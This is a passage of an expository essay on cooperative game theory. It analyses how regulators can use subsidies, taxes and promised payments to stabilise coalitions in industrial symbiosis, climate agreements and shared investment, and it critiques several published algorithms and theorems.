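| Smallest equal charge | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 13/6, 10/6, 13/6 | no |
| Larger equal charge | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0 | 13/6, 10/6, 13/6 | yes, just |
| Illustrative subsidy | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 5.5, 5, 5.5 | yes |
| Smallest subsidy | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 14/6, 11/6, 14/6 | no |
| Smallest subsidy for a fair division | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.5, 2, 2.5 | yes, just |

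The taxes from Algorithm 1 add up to 13, although a total of 1 is enough. The excess costs the firms nothing as long as they stay together. But the regulator does pay the subsidy of 10, when 0.5 would be enough for stability and 1 would also make the Shapley value stable.

Algorithm 1 also changes which allocation counts as fair. Each firm's Shapley value is 2 in the taxed game, even though j contributes less than the others in the original game. This is because every smaller group earns nothing in the taxed game, so the last firm to join adds all 6 units, and each firm is equally likely to be last. If a fourth firm with no waste to exchange joined the park, it would add nothing to any coalition in the original game, but it would be as indispensable as the others in the taxed game, and its Shapley value would be 1.5.

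An equal charge on every pair avoids this for the three firms. It lowers what a firm adds when it arrives second and raises what it adds when it arrives last by the same amount. Each firm arrives second as often as last, so its Shapley value does not change. A charge of 2/3 on each pair is therefore enough to keep the firms together while preserving the original differences in their pay.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues list autonomy among their criteria for a good scheme, meaning that the scheme should restrict the firms as little as possible. Algorithm 1 does poorly on this criterion because it makes every alternative to the grand coalition worthless.

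### The same game in different rules

Algorithm 1 depends on how the game is written, a problem that Yazdanpanah and colleagues do not mention. Ieong and Shoham show how to write any game without exclusions. Each pair gets a rule for what it earns beyond its members' separate values, and each larger group gets a rule that corrects the total of the rules for its subgroups. For the three firms, the pair rules add up to 13, so the rule for all three subtracts 7.

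| One rule per coalition | Value | Tax from Algorithm 1 | Rules without exclusions | Value | Tax from Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i and j, without k | 4 | 4 | i and j | 4 | 0 |
| i and k, without j | 5 | 5 | i and k | 5 | 0 |
| j and k, without i | 4 | 4 | j and k | 4 | 0 |
| i, j and k | 6 | 0 | i, j and k | −7 | 0 |

Both lists describe the same game. But every rule in the second list applies to the grand coalition, so the algorithm adds no tax and the core stays empty.

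Another version of the list makes the algorithm pay firms to leave. It gives i and j a value of 7, subtracts 3 if k is absent, subtracts 1 if all three are present, and keeps the first list's rules for ik and jk. The pair ij still earns 4, and all three firms together still earn 6. The rule that subtracts 3 does not apply to the grand coalition, so the algorithm cancels it with a subsidy of 3. Firms i and j would then earn 7 if they left, more than the 6 that all three firms earn together.

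The regulator can avoid the problem by calculating what each coalition earns and taxing that amount, but this requires going through every coalition. A flat charge needs only n + 1 rules, however the game is written. The n rules that gave every coalition a value of 1 can instead charge every coalition the same amount, and one more can refund the grand coalition. In a superadditive game without negative values, a charge of v(N) is always enough.

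### Which groups can a policy promote together?

Incentives that hold one promoted group together may break up another. If two promoted groups share a firm, that firm can join only one of them at a time. Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore argue that promoted groups should have no members in common.

The versions of this work differ on how far promoted groups may overlap. In the 2020 papers, the main theorem for several promoted groups requires only that no firm belongs to all the groups. The workshop version, Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm's *A Multiagent Framework for Coordinating Industrial Symbiotic Networks*, has the same condition. The corresponding theorem in Yazdanpanah's doctoral thesis, *Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis Systems* (2019), has the stricter condition that no two promoted groups share a firm.

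The pairs ij, ik and jk show why the difference matters. No firm belongs to all three pairs, so they meet the condition in the 2020 papers, but every two of them share a firm. Suppose that single firms still earn nothing, and let p(ij), p(ik) and p(jk) be what the pairs earn after any subsidies and taxes. If i and j form a pair, k is left with nothing and would accept almost any offer. To stay, i must receive at least p(ik) and j at least p(jk), so

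p(ij) ≥ p(ik) + p(jk).

The same must hold for the other two pairs for them to be stable when they form too. Adding the three inequalities shows that the sum of the three values is at least twice itself, so it cannot be positive. The regulator can therefore make all three pairs stable only by taxing away everything they earn.

Under the weaker condition, the claim that no promoted group contains another can also fail. For example, if a policy promotes {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, no firm is in all three groups, but the second group contains the first.

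The proof of the main theorem needs repair even when the promoted groups are separate. It runs Algorithm 1 once for each promoted group and combines the resulting rules. Suppose the policy promotes the pairs 12 (firms 1 and 2) and 34 (firms 3 and 4). If each run considers only the members of one pair, no run taxes coalitions that mix the pairs, such as 13 or all four firms. If each run considers the whole game, the run for 12 taxes 34 and the run for 34 taxes 12, so neither promoted pair keeps anything.

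A simpler construction works if no two promoted groups share a firm. The regulator neither taxes nor subsidises the promoted groups, and taxes away the full value of every other coalition. Each promoted group can then divide its earnings in any way that gives no firm a negative payoff, and no firm can gain by leaving. An equal split within each group is fair in the papers' sense, because it is the Shapley value of the group's taxed game.

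This construction also taxes permitted groups, although they are supposed to be neutral. The regulator cannot always avoid this. If it promotes the pair ij and permits ik, firm i can earn more by joining k unless the regulator taxes ik or pays someone to prevent the switch.

### The price of promoting a pair

Suppose the regulator wants i and k to work together without j. They earn 5 as a pair. Either of them would earn 4 with j, and since j earns nothing alone, it could offer its partner almost all of that. So i and k each need 4 to stay, or 8 in total, and the pair needs a subsidy of 3.

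Paying j to stay alone costs only 1.5, as in the earlier example of supporting the best coalition structure, because a single payment to j weakens the offers to both i and k. A payment to the pair has to cover each offer separately.

If the regulator uses only taxes, its taxes on ij and jk must add up to 3. It must also tax the coalition of all three firms by 1, because they would earn 6 together and the promoted structure earns only 5.

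| Promoted pair | Subsidy to the pair | Or subsidy to the firm left out | Or taxes on the other pairs, in total | With a tax on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i and k | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| i and j, or j and k | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |

Yazdanpanah and colleagues assign subsidies to promoted coalitions and taxes to prohibited ones, and their example prohibits single-firm coalitions. A regulator following that policy could not pay j for working alone, even though this would be the cheapest way to protect the pair it wants.

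### Making a prohibited coalition fail

The papers also claim that their taxes make every prohibited coalition unimplementable, but a tax of 5 on i and k is a counterexample. It leaves the pair with a total of 0, and each also earns 0 alone. The Shapley value gives each of them 0, so neither gains by leaving and the pair remains implementable. The regulator must tax the pair by more than 5 to make it unimplementable.

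Every superadditive two-firm game is implementable, so a regulator can block a pair only by making its members earn less together than they would apart. A policy that prohibits pairs therefore makes the taxed game non-superadditive.

The example policy prohibits single firms, but Algorithm 1 does not tax them because they have no savings. If the three firms never cooperate and continue to discharge their waste, they owe nothing. The regulator could charge each single firm 1, but a pair that earns exactly nothing would then become attractive again, because its members would lose a total of 2 if they stayed apart. The tax on i and k would then have to exceed 7.

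If a policy prohibited all three firms from working together, the regulator would not need to tax their coalition, because the core of the original game is already empty.

### When a merger pays too well

Suppose firms 1 and 2 save 4 together, firms 3 and 4 also save 4, and all four save 10. Other pairs save nothing. Each group of three includes either firms 1 and 2 or firms 3 and 4, and saves only that pair's 4. The government promotes these two pairs but wants to prevent all four firms from cooperating, perhaps because that would mean transporting hazardous waste between two sites.

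Superadditivity now undermines the policy. The pairs earn 8 in total, and however they divide it, the four firms could together earn 2 more by merging. To prevent the merger, the tax on it and the subsidies to the pairs must total at least 2. The regulator could tax the merger by 2, pay each pair 1, or combine a tax of 1 with a subsidy of 0.5 to each pair.

If the tax is exactly 2, the four firms earn 8 whether or not they merge. Giving each firm 2 is stable in both cases, so the regulator needs a slightly higher tax to prevent the merger. With a tax above 2, the game is no longer superadditive, because the four firms earn less merged than as two separate pairs.

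The core of the grand coalition is then the wrong test of success. With a tax of 3, the four firms together earn 7, which is too little to give each of the two pairs the 4 it could earn alone. The core is therefore empty, even though the two pairs are stable.

Aumann and Drèze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, define the core for any division of the players into coalitions. Each coalition in the structure shares exactly its own value, and no group of players can gain by leaving, even if its members come from different coalitions. If this core is not empty, it equals the core of the superadditive cover, the game in which each group's value is the highest total it can get by staying whole or splitting into smaller coalitions.

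A stable structure must therefore earn at least as much as any other structure. In the original four-firm game, the two pairs earn 8 and the merger earns 10, so no division makes the pairs stable. A tax of 3 on the merger reduces its earnings to 7, and the pairs' 8 is then the most any structure earns. The taxes of 1 and 2 on the coalition of all three firms in the table above follow from the same test, since each equals the amount by which the coalition's 6 units exceed what the promoted pair earns.

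If a government prevents the merger, the four firms together save 2 units less. To justify this, the government needs a reason beyond the firms' savings, such as harm to people living along the transport route.

Aumann and Drèze would treat a legal ban as part of the game. They note that merging may not be worthwhile because acting together is difficult, costly or illegal, and they assign a forbidden coalition a value of minus infinity. In their view, an illegal coalition should not count as a threat in bargaining either. We can think of a prohibitive tax as a finite version of such a ban.

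The policy can also change how much identical firms earn. Aumann and Drèze prove that two interchangeable players in different coalitions receive the same payoff in any stable division. Suppose firms 1 and 3 supply the same waste and firms 2 and 4 can use it. Any supplier and user save 4 together, and all four firms save 8. If firm 1 received more than firm 3, firms 2 and 3 could both gain by working together.

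If the government promotes 12 and 34 and taxes away the savings of all other coalitions, this competition disappears. The division would be stable even if firm 1 took all 4 units from its pair and firm 3 got nothing from its own. The suppliers do the same work as before, but the policy limits which customers they can threaten to serve.

### Giving the taxes back

Firms may leave a promoted group even when this costs them money, for example because they distrust a partner. The regulator then collects taxes, which Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose to give to firms in promoted groups that did form. They call this a "Robin-Hood" principle.

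Their Algorithm 2 puts all these firms into one set U and computes each firm's Shapley value φᵢ in the original game restricted to U. If the regulator has collected τ, firm i receives

τφᵢ/v(U).

The Shapley values add up to v(U), so the payments add up to τ and the budget balances. For example, suppose a promoted pair forms and saves 4, while two other firms form a prohibited pair and owe a tax of 3. Each firm in the promoted pair has a Shapley value of 2 and receives 1.5.

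The method does not work for the three firms. If i and k leave, they owe 5, but the only promoted group has not formed, so U is empty and the formula divides by zero. This happens whenever the grand coalition is the only promoted group, because tax is owed only when it does not form, and then nobody qualifies for a payment. The regulator would have to keep the money or find another use for it.

If several promoted groups form, U combines them, so the payments also depend on savings from a merger that the policy may have prevented. Suppose firms 1 and 2 save 6, firms 3 and 4 save 2, all four would save 10 by merging, and no other combination adds savings. The Shapley values are 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so firms 3 and 4 together receive 30% of the tax revenue, although they produce only 25% of the actual savings. Aumann and Drèze's version of the Shapley value, which is calculated separately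 for each coalition in the structure, would give them 25%.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also claim that the payments keep all four properties of the Shapley value, but dividing by v(U) breaks additivity, which requires the payments for two games combined to equal the sum of the payments for each. Suppose three firms form a promoted group that handles two kinds of waste. Firms 1 and 2 together save 4 on one kind, firms 2 and 3 together save 2 on the other, and the regulator has 3 to distribute for each kind. If it treats the two kinds separately, the firms receive 1.5, 3 and 1.5 in total. If it combines them, they receive 2, 3 and 1.

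Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that the regulator should make these payments only after the groups have formed, because expecting a payment could otherwise give firms a reason to leave. This precaution is harder to maintain when the same firms meet every year. Once they have seen how the regulator distributes the money, they can take the next payment into account when deciding whether to cooperate.

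## From a stable division to a coalition that forms: strategic play, spillovers and uncertain values

A non-empty core means that a stable division exists, but it doesn't show whether the players would form the coalition. The core does not model strategic choices, such as a firm choosing its partners with next year's payment in mind.

Suppose the regulator offers the three firms the subsidy of 0.5 and proposes the stable payoffs of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Each firm decides separately whether to sign. The agreement takes effect only if all three sign, and if it fails, any firm that signed loses the 0.1 it spent on preparations. All three sign if each expects the others to, but if each expects the others to refuse, none signs because it would lose the 0.1, and the coalition never forms. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep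 theirs.

The regulator can remove the bad equilibrium by promising 0.2 to any firm that signs if the coalition then fails to form. Signing is then the better choice whatever the others do, so all three sign and the regulator pays only the subsidy of 0.5, not the promised 0.2.

### Promises that nobody collects

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study what an outside party can achieve with promises like this, an idea that dates from 2004. The outside party can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players trust it to pay. It cannot change the rules, forbid choices or fine anyone. It assumes only that the players avoid dominated choices. A choice is dominated if another is at least as good whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. The k in the name is the most the outside party would have to pay if the players avoid such choices.

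In their example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent earns 6 as the only user of the fast one and 4 as the only user of the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each earns half as much. To make them choose different providers, the outside party promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast one, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does best by choosing the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does best by choosing the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different providers, and the outside party pays nothing.

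For a single outcome z, in a finite game where every player has at least two choices, the smallest sufficient payment is

k(z) = Σ max [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, z₋ᵢ is what the other players do in z, and the maximum is over player i's choices x. Each term is the most that one player could gain by being the only one to depart from z, so the price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. Getting both agents to use the fast provider would cost 2, because each would earn 3 there and could earn 4 by switching.

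This formula can give a price of zero even when the core is empty. Suppose the three firms receive no subsidy and plan to split their 6 units equally. A firm that refuses to sign gets nothing instead of 2, so it is an equilibrium for all three to sign. But the formula covers only deviations by a single player, and i and k could still gain 1 by leaving together.

The regulator cannot stop i and k from leaving with a promise that costs it nothing. Promising money to i or k if they leave makes leaving more attractive, and promising it to j does not reduce the pair's 5 units. Only a promise that pays when all three stay can help, and the regulator has to pay it because that is the outcome it wants. By the Bondareva–Shapley inequalities, the amount must be at least 0.5. A tax on leavers costs nothing when it works, but it requires a power that Monderer and Tennenholtz's outside party lacks.

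The price is also harder to compute when several outcomes are acceptable. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Game Implementation* that finding the cheapest promises is then NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero. The problem is hard because each unwanted choice has to be paired with a wanted one that the promises will make better. Monderer and Tennenholtz had announced a hardness result earlier, but their proof contained an error.

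### A cooperative game as a game of individual choices

In the industrial symbiosis papers, a coalition is implementable if it can divide its value fairly and stably. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, instead applies the term to whole games. Chan starts with a game in which each player chooses separately, then considers every way of grouping the players and lets each group choose jointly to maximise its total payoff. The cooperative game is implementable if, under every grouping, each group's total payoff in equilibrium equals its value in the cooperative game.

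Chan's games can have spillovers, meaning that a coalition's value may depend on how the other players group themselves. Such a game is superadditive if two coalitions never earn less by merging while the other players keep their grouping, and strictly superadditive if they always earn more. Chan proves that every strictly superadditive game with spillovers is implementable in Nash equilibrium.

In his construction, each player names a coalition that includes them. If all the members of a coalition S name S, they are matched. If everyone is matched, each coalition splits its value equally among its members. Otherwise, with m of the n players matched, the payoffs are

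- −θn for each unmatched player;
- θ(n − m) + |S| for each matched player in coalition S.

If θ is large enough, the members of any coalition do best jointly by naming that coalition, whatever the others do. Splitting into smaller matched groups would be less profitable because the game is strictly superadditive. If merging were only as profitable as splitting, there could be several equilibria, and with spillovers these might give outsiders different payoffs. These ties cause no problem in games without spillovers, and Chan extends the theorem to all such games that are superadditive.

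Suppose two firms save 6 together and nothing apart, and θ is 3. If both name the pair, they get 3 each. If only one does, it loses 6 and the other gets 4. If each names only itself, both get nothing. A firm choosing alone therefore does better to name itself whatever the other does, so both get nothing. They save the 6 only if a contract already binds them to choose together. The theorem assumes such contracts and does not cover how players come to sign them.

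Implementability in this sense does not imply stability either. The three-firm game is strictly superadditive, so Chan's theorem applies to it, but its core is empty.

To use the construction, a regulator would have to control the payoffs for every combination of choices, collect the penalties, finance the bonuses and enforce the contracts inside each coalition. With 20 players, each would choose among 524,288 coalitions. Chan instead aims to show that cooperative games can summarise ordinary strategic ones.

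### When outsiders gain from cooperation

Climate agreements have large spillovers, because a cut in greenhouse gas emissions benefits every country, including those that do nothing. Suppose each of four identical countries gains 1 from every unit of emissions cut anywhere, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a coalition of s countries, each member takes the others' gains into account and cuts s units.

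| Countries cooperating | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 19 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 26 |
| 4 | 8 | – | 32 |

This game is strictly superadditive, yet a country that leaves the four-country coalition while the other three keep cooperating raises its payoff from 8 to 9.5, because it saves 7.5 in costs and loses only 6 in benefits. Superadditivity guarantees that the four countries' total payoff falls when one leaves. Here it falls by 6, from 32 to 26, but the other three together lose more than that.

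Giving every country its payoff from free-riding would take 4 × 9.5 = 38, which is 6 more than the four have. Transfers among them cannot fill this gap, and no outsider can pay a subsidy because every country is already in the game. A charge of 1.5 on a country that leaves would be enough, but no authority above sovereign states can collect it.

Stability therefore depends on what the remaining countries do. If they also stop cooperating, the country that left gets only 3.5, and an equal split of the 32 units is stable. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens based a transfer scheme on this threat in the 1990s. Eyckmans and Tulkens explain in *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements* (2005) that the scheme gives each country its payoff without any cooperation plus a share of the worldwide gain. If the shares are proportional to the damage each country would suffer from a further unit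 of emissions, no group can do better by leaving.

The threat may not be credible. In the four-country example, the three remaining countries would each lose 2 by carrying it out. Eyckmans and Tulkens cite an argument by Chander that far-sighted members would leave such a reduced coalition anyway, each for its own benefit. But in this example, one of the three would gain nothing by leaving, since it gets 5.5 either way.

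Johan Eyckmans and Michael Finus proposed a scheme that does not rely on the threat, and later explored it with Carlo Carraro. It gives each member of a coalition what it would get by leaving while the others carry on, then divides whatever is left. This works only if the coalition earns enough to cover these claims. The four countries together do not earn enough, but three of them earn 16.5, which exactly covers their claims of 5.5 each. The fourth stays out, and the world achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

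The same question arises when firms form a cartel. In Chan's model of firms that choose how much to produce, suppose that three firms with almost equal costs earn 9 each as competitors and 36 in total as a cartel. A firm that leaves the cartel earns 16 if the other two stay together and 9 if they split up. To keep all three firms from leaving, the cartel would need to earn at least 48 in the first case but only 27 in the second. Since it earns 36, it can be stable only if a departure would break it up.

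This example also shows that spillovers can destroy superadditivity. If two of the three competitors merge, they earn 16 together instead of 18, because they cut their output and the third firm expands. Chan argues that players who merge can always do at least as well as before, because they can keep making the same choices, but this does not account for how outsiders react.

### What transfers achieved in climate models

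Eyckmans and Tulkens tested both schemes on a model of the world economy with six regions. Without transfers, China loses from full cooperation. It has to cut emissions a lot because it can do so cheaply, and it is assumed to place a low value on avoiding climate damage.

Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens (2010), in *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions*, repeated the exercise with newer data. Without transfers, 18 smaller coalitions could do better than under full cooperation, but none could with a version of the Chander–Tulkens transfers. China would go from losing $92 billion to gaining $104 billion, while the United States would pay $312 billion and still gain $368 billion, in 1990 dollars over the whole period of the model. Some margins are very thin. For example, the five regions other than the former Soviet Union would gain only 0.012% by staying with it, so a small error in the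 data could reverse the result.

If the remaining members keep cooperating after one leaves, full cooperation fails in this model even with transfers. Smaller coalitions can survive, but which ones depends on the data. In the 2005 version, a coalition of the United States, the European Union, China and the "rest of the world" region could cover its members' claims, and it closed 94.5% of the welfare gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. In the updated model, the same coalition can no longer cover those claims. Replacing the European Union with Japan and the former Soviet Union makes the coalition stable again, with almost the same world welfare. Bréchet and colleagues explain that the European Union expects large climate damage, so its membership commits the others to expensive emission cuts.

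Transfers designed to counter the wrong threat can keep one member in a coalition but give another a reason to leave. In the model, the coalition representing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, consists of Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union. Without transfers, the former Soviet Union would be better off outside. The Chander–Tulkens transfers give the former Soviet Union enough to stay but cost Japan so much that it would rather leave. The Eyckmans–Finus scheme keeps all three in, but the coalition closes only 2.9% of the welfare gap.

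A broader comparison of five models, *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2015), finds that in most of them, transfers designed to counter free-riding allow stable coalitions to close much of the gap. *The incentives to participate in and the stability of international climate coalitions* uses one of those models, WITCH, and reports less optimistic results. Only a coalition of virtually all regions could keep greenhouse gas concentrations below 550 parts per million. That coalition is profitable as a whole, but neither it nor any smaller coalition large enough to matter appears stable.

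Countries can make such transfers without a common treasury. Eyckmans and Tulkens point out that a treaty can give more tradable emission permits to the countries that should receive money, and those countries can then sell them to the others.

### Values that nobody knows in advance

The climate models also show how uncertain coalition values can be. Lessmann and colleagues report that the average carbon price under full cooperation in 2100 ranges from $208 to $966 per tonne of carbon, and that the models differ on which region would lose the most from further warming.

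One cautious response is to look for the robust core, which contains the divisions that remain stable for every set of values that might occur. Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, consider this requirement too strict for investors, who always take some risk. In their model, a telecom network owner and several service providers jointly finance computing equipment close to users without knowing future demand. The grand coalition is stable when revenues equal their expected values, and Sakr and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that it remains stable when revenues differ from those values.

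In their simulations, the bound reaches 1 when the service providers are of similar size. When revenues vary widely, the bound can fall close to zero, which leaves the true probability unknown. For such cases they also calculate the probability that every investor at least breaks even, which can still be high.

A subsidy or tax can make a coalition more likely to be stable. Suppose that i and k could earn anything from 4 to 6 by leaving, with all values equally likely, and that the other values in the three-firm game are certain.

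| Subsidy alone | Or charge per departing coalition alone | Probability of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 100% |

The regulator pays for extra certainty if it uses a subsidy, but not if it uses a charge that keeps everyone in.

The subsidy needed also depends on when the firms fix their shares. Suppose that one pair will be worth 5 and the other two pairs 4 each, but nobody knows yet whether the valuable pair will be ij or ik. If the firms can wait until they know, a subsidy of 0.5 is enough in either case. If they have to fix their payoffs now, i needs 3 and the others 2 each, which takes a subsidy of 1. A contract that adjusts the shares to the outcome would therefore halve the subsidy.

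Waiting has a drawback if it lets some players avoid the risk. Sakr and colleagues cite earlier research on network investment in which letting competitors join after demand was known could reduce the area the network covered. The remedy proposed in that research was to let competitors commit early and charge latecomers a risk premium.

### Payoffs that money cannot move

So far the members of a coalition could divide its value however they liked. Bus passengers cannot, because a passenger with good service cannot give part of it to someone else. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2026) studies groups that pool their budgets to produce public goods such as bus lines. A group leaves only if it can make all its members better off with its own budget.

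In their model, a stable plan always exists if nobody dislikes any of the goods. They also give an example in which no plan is stable. Three players each have a budget of 1, and there are two goods, each costing 1 per unit. Players 1 and 2 gain 2/3 from each unit of the first good and 1/3 from each unit of the second. Player 3 loses 2/3 from each unit of the first good and gains 1/3 from each unit of the second.

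On their own, players 1 and 2 would buy two units of the first good and get 4/3 each, while player 3 would buy one unit of the second and get 1/3. If all three pool their budgets, giving players 1 and 2 their 4/3 requires at least one unit of the first good, which leaves player 3 with nothing. Merging hurts player 3 by exposing them to a good that would otherwise have affected only players 1 and 2, so the game is not superadditive in the corresponding sense.

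Martínez Mori and Toriello explain that a subsidy would add to the grand coalition's budget, while a charge would reduce the benefit that each departing member receives. In the example, an extra budget of 1/4 is enough. The players can then buy 0.75 units of the first good and 2.5 of the second, which gives them 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3. A charge of 1/12 per departing member would be equivalent, because another quarter unit of the second good is worth 1/12 to each player. Without a good that everyone values, a larger budget might not help.

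Checking whether a plan is stable can be difficult even when a stable plan is guaranteed to exist. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so a transport agency may be unable to confirm that no group could do better by breaking away.

### Finding out the true values

A regulator who relies on the firms' own figures gives them a reason to exaggerate. If i and k claim they could earn 6 instead of 5 by leaving, the subsidy rises from 0.5 to 1 and the stable payoffs become 3, 1 and 3. Firms i and k each gain 0.5, at the expense of firm j and the regulator. Sakr and colleagues mention a similar problem in network investment, where an established firm may overstate its costs to discourage others from joining.

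The regulator can base payments on things it can check, as the levy on machines did, but those things may not reveal what a group could earn if it left. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when players have private information, promises generally cannot steer them at no cost. They find an exception in certain versions of the VCG auction, which charges each winner for the loss their win causes the other bidders.

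A tax requires less information than a subsidy. In a superadditive game without negative values, a tax of v(N) on any group that leaves is always enough, so the regulator needs to know only what all the players earn together. If the regulator knew only that v(N) is 6 in a three-player game of this kind, it would have to pay a subsidy of 3 to be sure of stabilising the game.

### Hidden deals

Promises that should cost nothing can become expensive if the agents collude. In the example with two service providers, the agents earn 10 in total when they choose different providers. If they secretly agree to both choose the fast one, they earn 6 and collect the promised 10, which gives them 16 to share. The outside party can prevent this by promising less. If it promises just over 1 to agent 1 and just over 4 to agent 2, it can still steer their separate choices, and the agents would get only about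 7 or 8 in total by colluding.

Firms might also try to collect a subsidy for a coalition they only pretend to form. For example, firms i and k could pay j to sign the agreement and then exchange waste only with each other. Superadditivity makes this much less tempting, because the three firms share 6.5 if they really cooperate and only 5.5 if they pretend.

Secret departures are a bigger problem for taxes. If i and k have a one-in-four chance of being caught when they trade secretly, a tax of 1/3 has to rise to 4/3 to have the same expected effect. Inspections that raise the chance of detection allow a lower tax.

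### Keeping promises and threats

Once the three hospitals have bought the advanced X-ray machine, the mayor no longer needs to pay them. If they foresee this, they may not buy it. If the mayor pays in advance, two of them may take the money and buy a standard machine. The mayor can avoid both problems by depositing the $1.5 million with a third party that pays the seller on delivery. If the cooperation continues for years, the regulator can pay in instalments.

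A regulator has less reason to abandon a tax on a group that leaves than a threat that destroys value, because collecting the tax brings in money. If the four countries stop cooperating after one leaves, they earn 14 in total, and a new agreement would bring them another 18. A larger gain from merging gives them more reason to forgive the country that left, so superadditivity weakens the threat meant to hold the coalition together. *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink, 2008) finds that the transfer rule that best stabilises a climate agreement may no longer be best when countries can renegotiate.

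Deposits can replace some of these threats. Chen and colleagues mention the blockchain network Ethereum, where participants who help confirm transactions put up a stake and can lose it if they depart from the consensus. In the four-country example, a deposit of 1.5 per country, lost on leaving, would cancel the gain from free-riding. A country could still refuse to pay the deposit, so the agreement would have to take effect only after all four had paid. If one held out, the other three would each have to accept 3.5, even though they could get 5.5 by going ahead without it.
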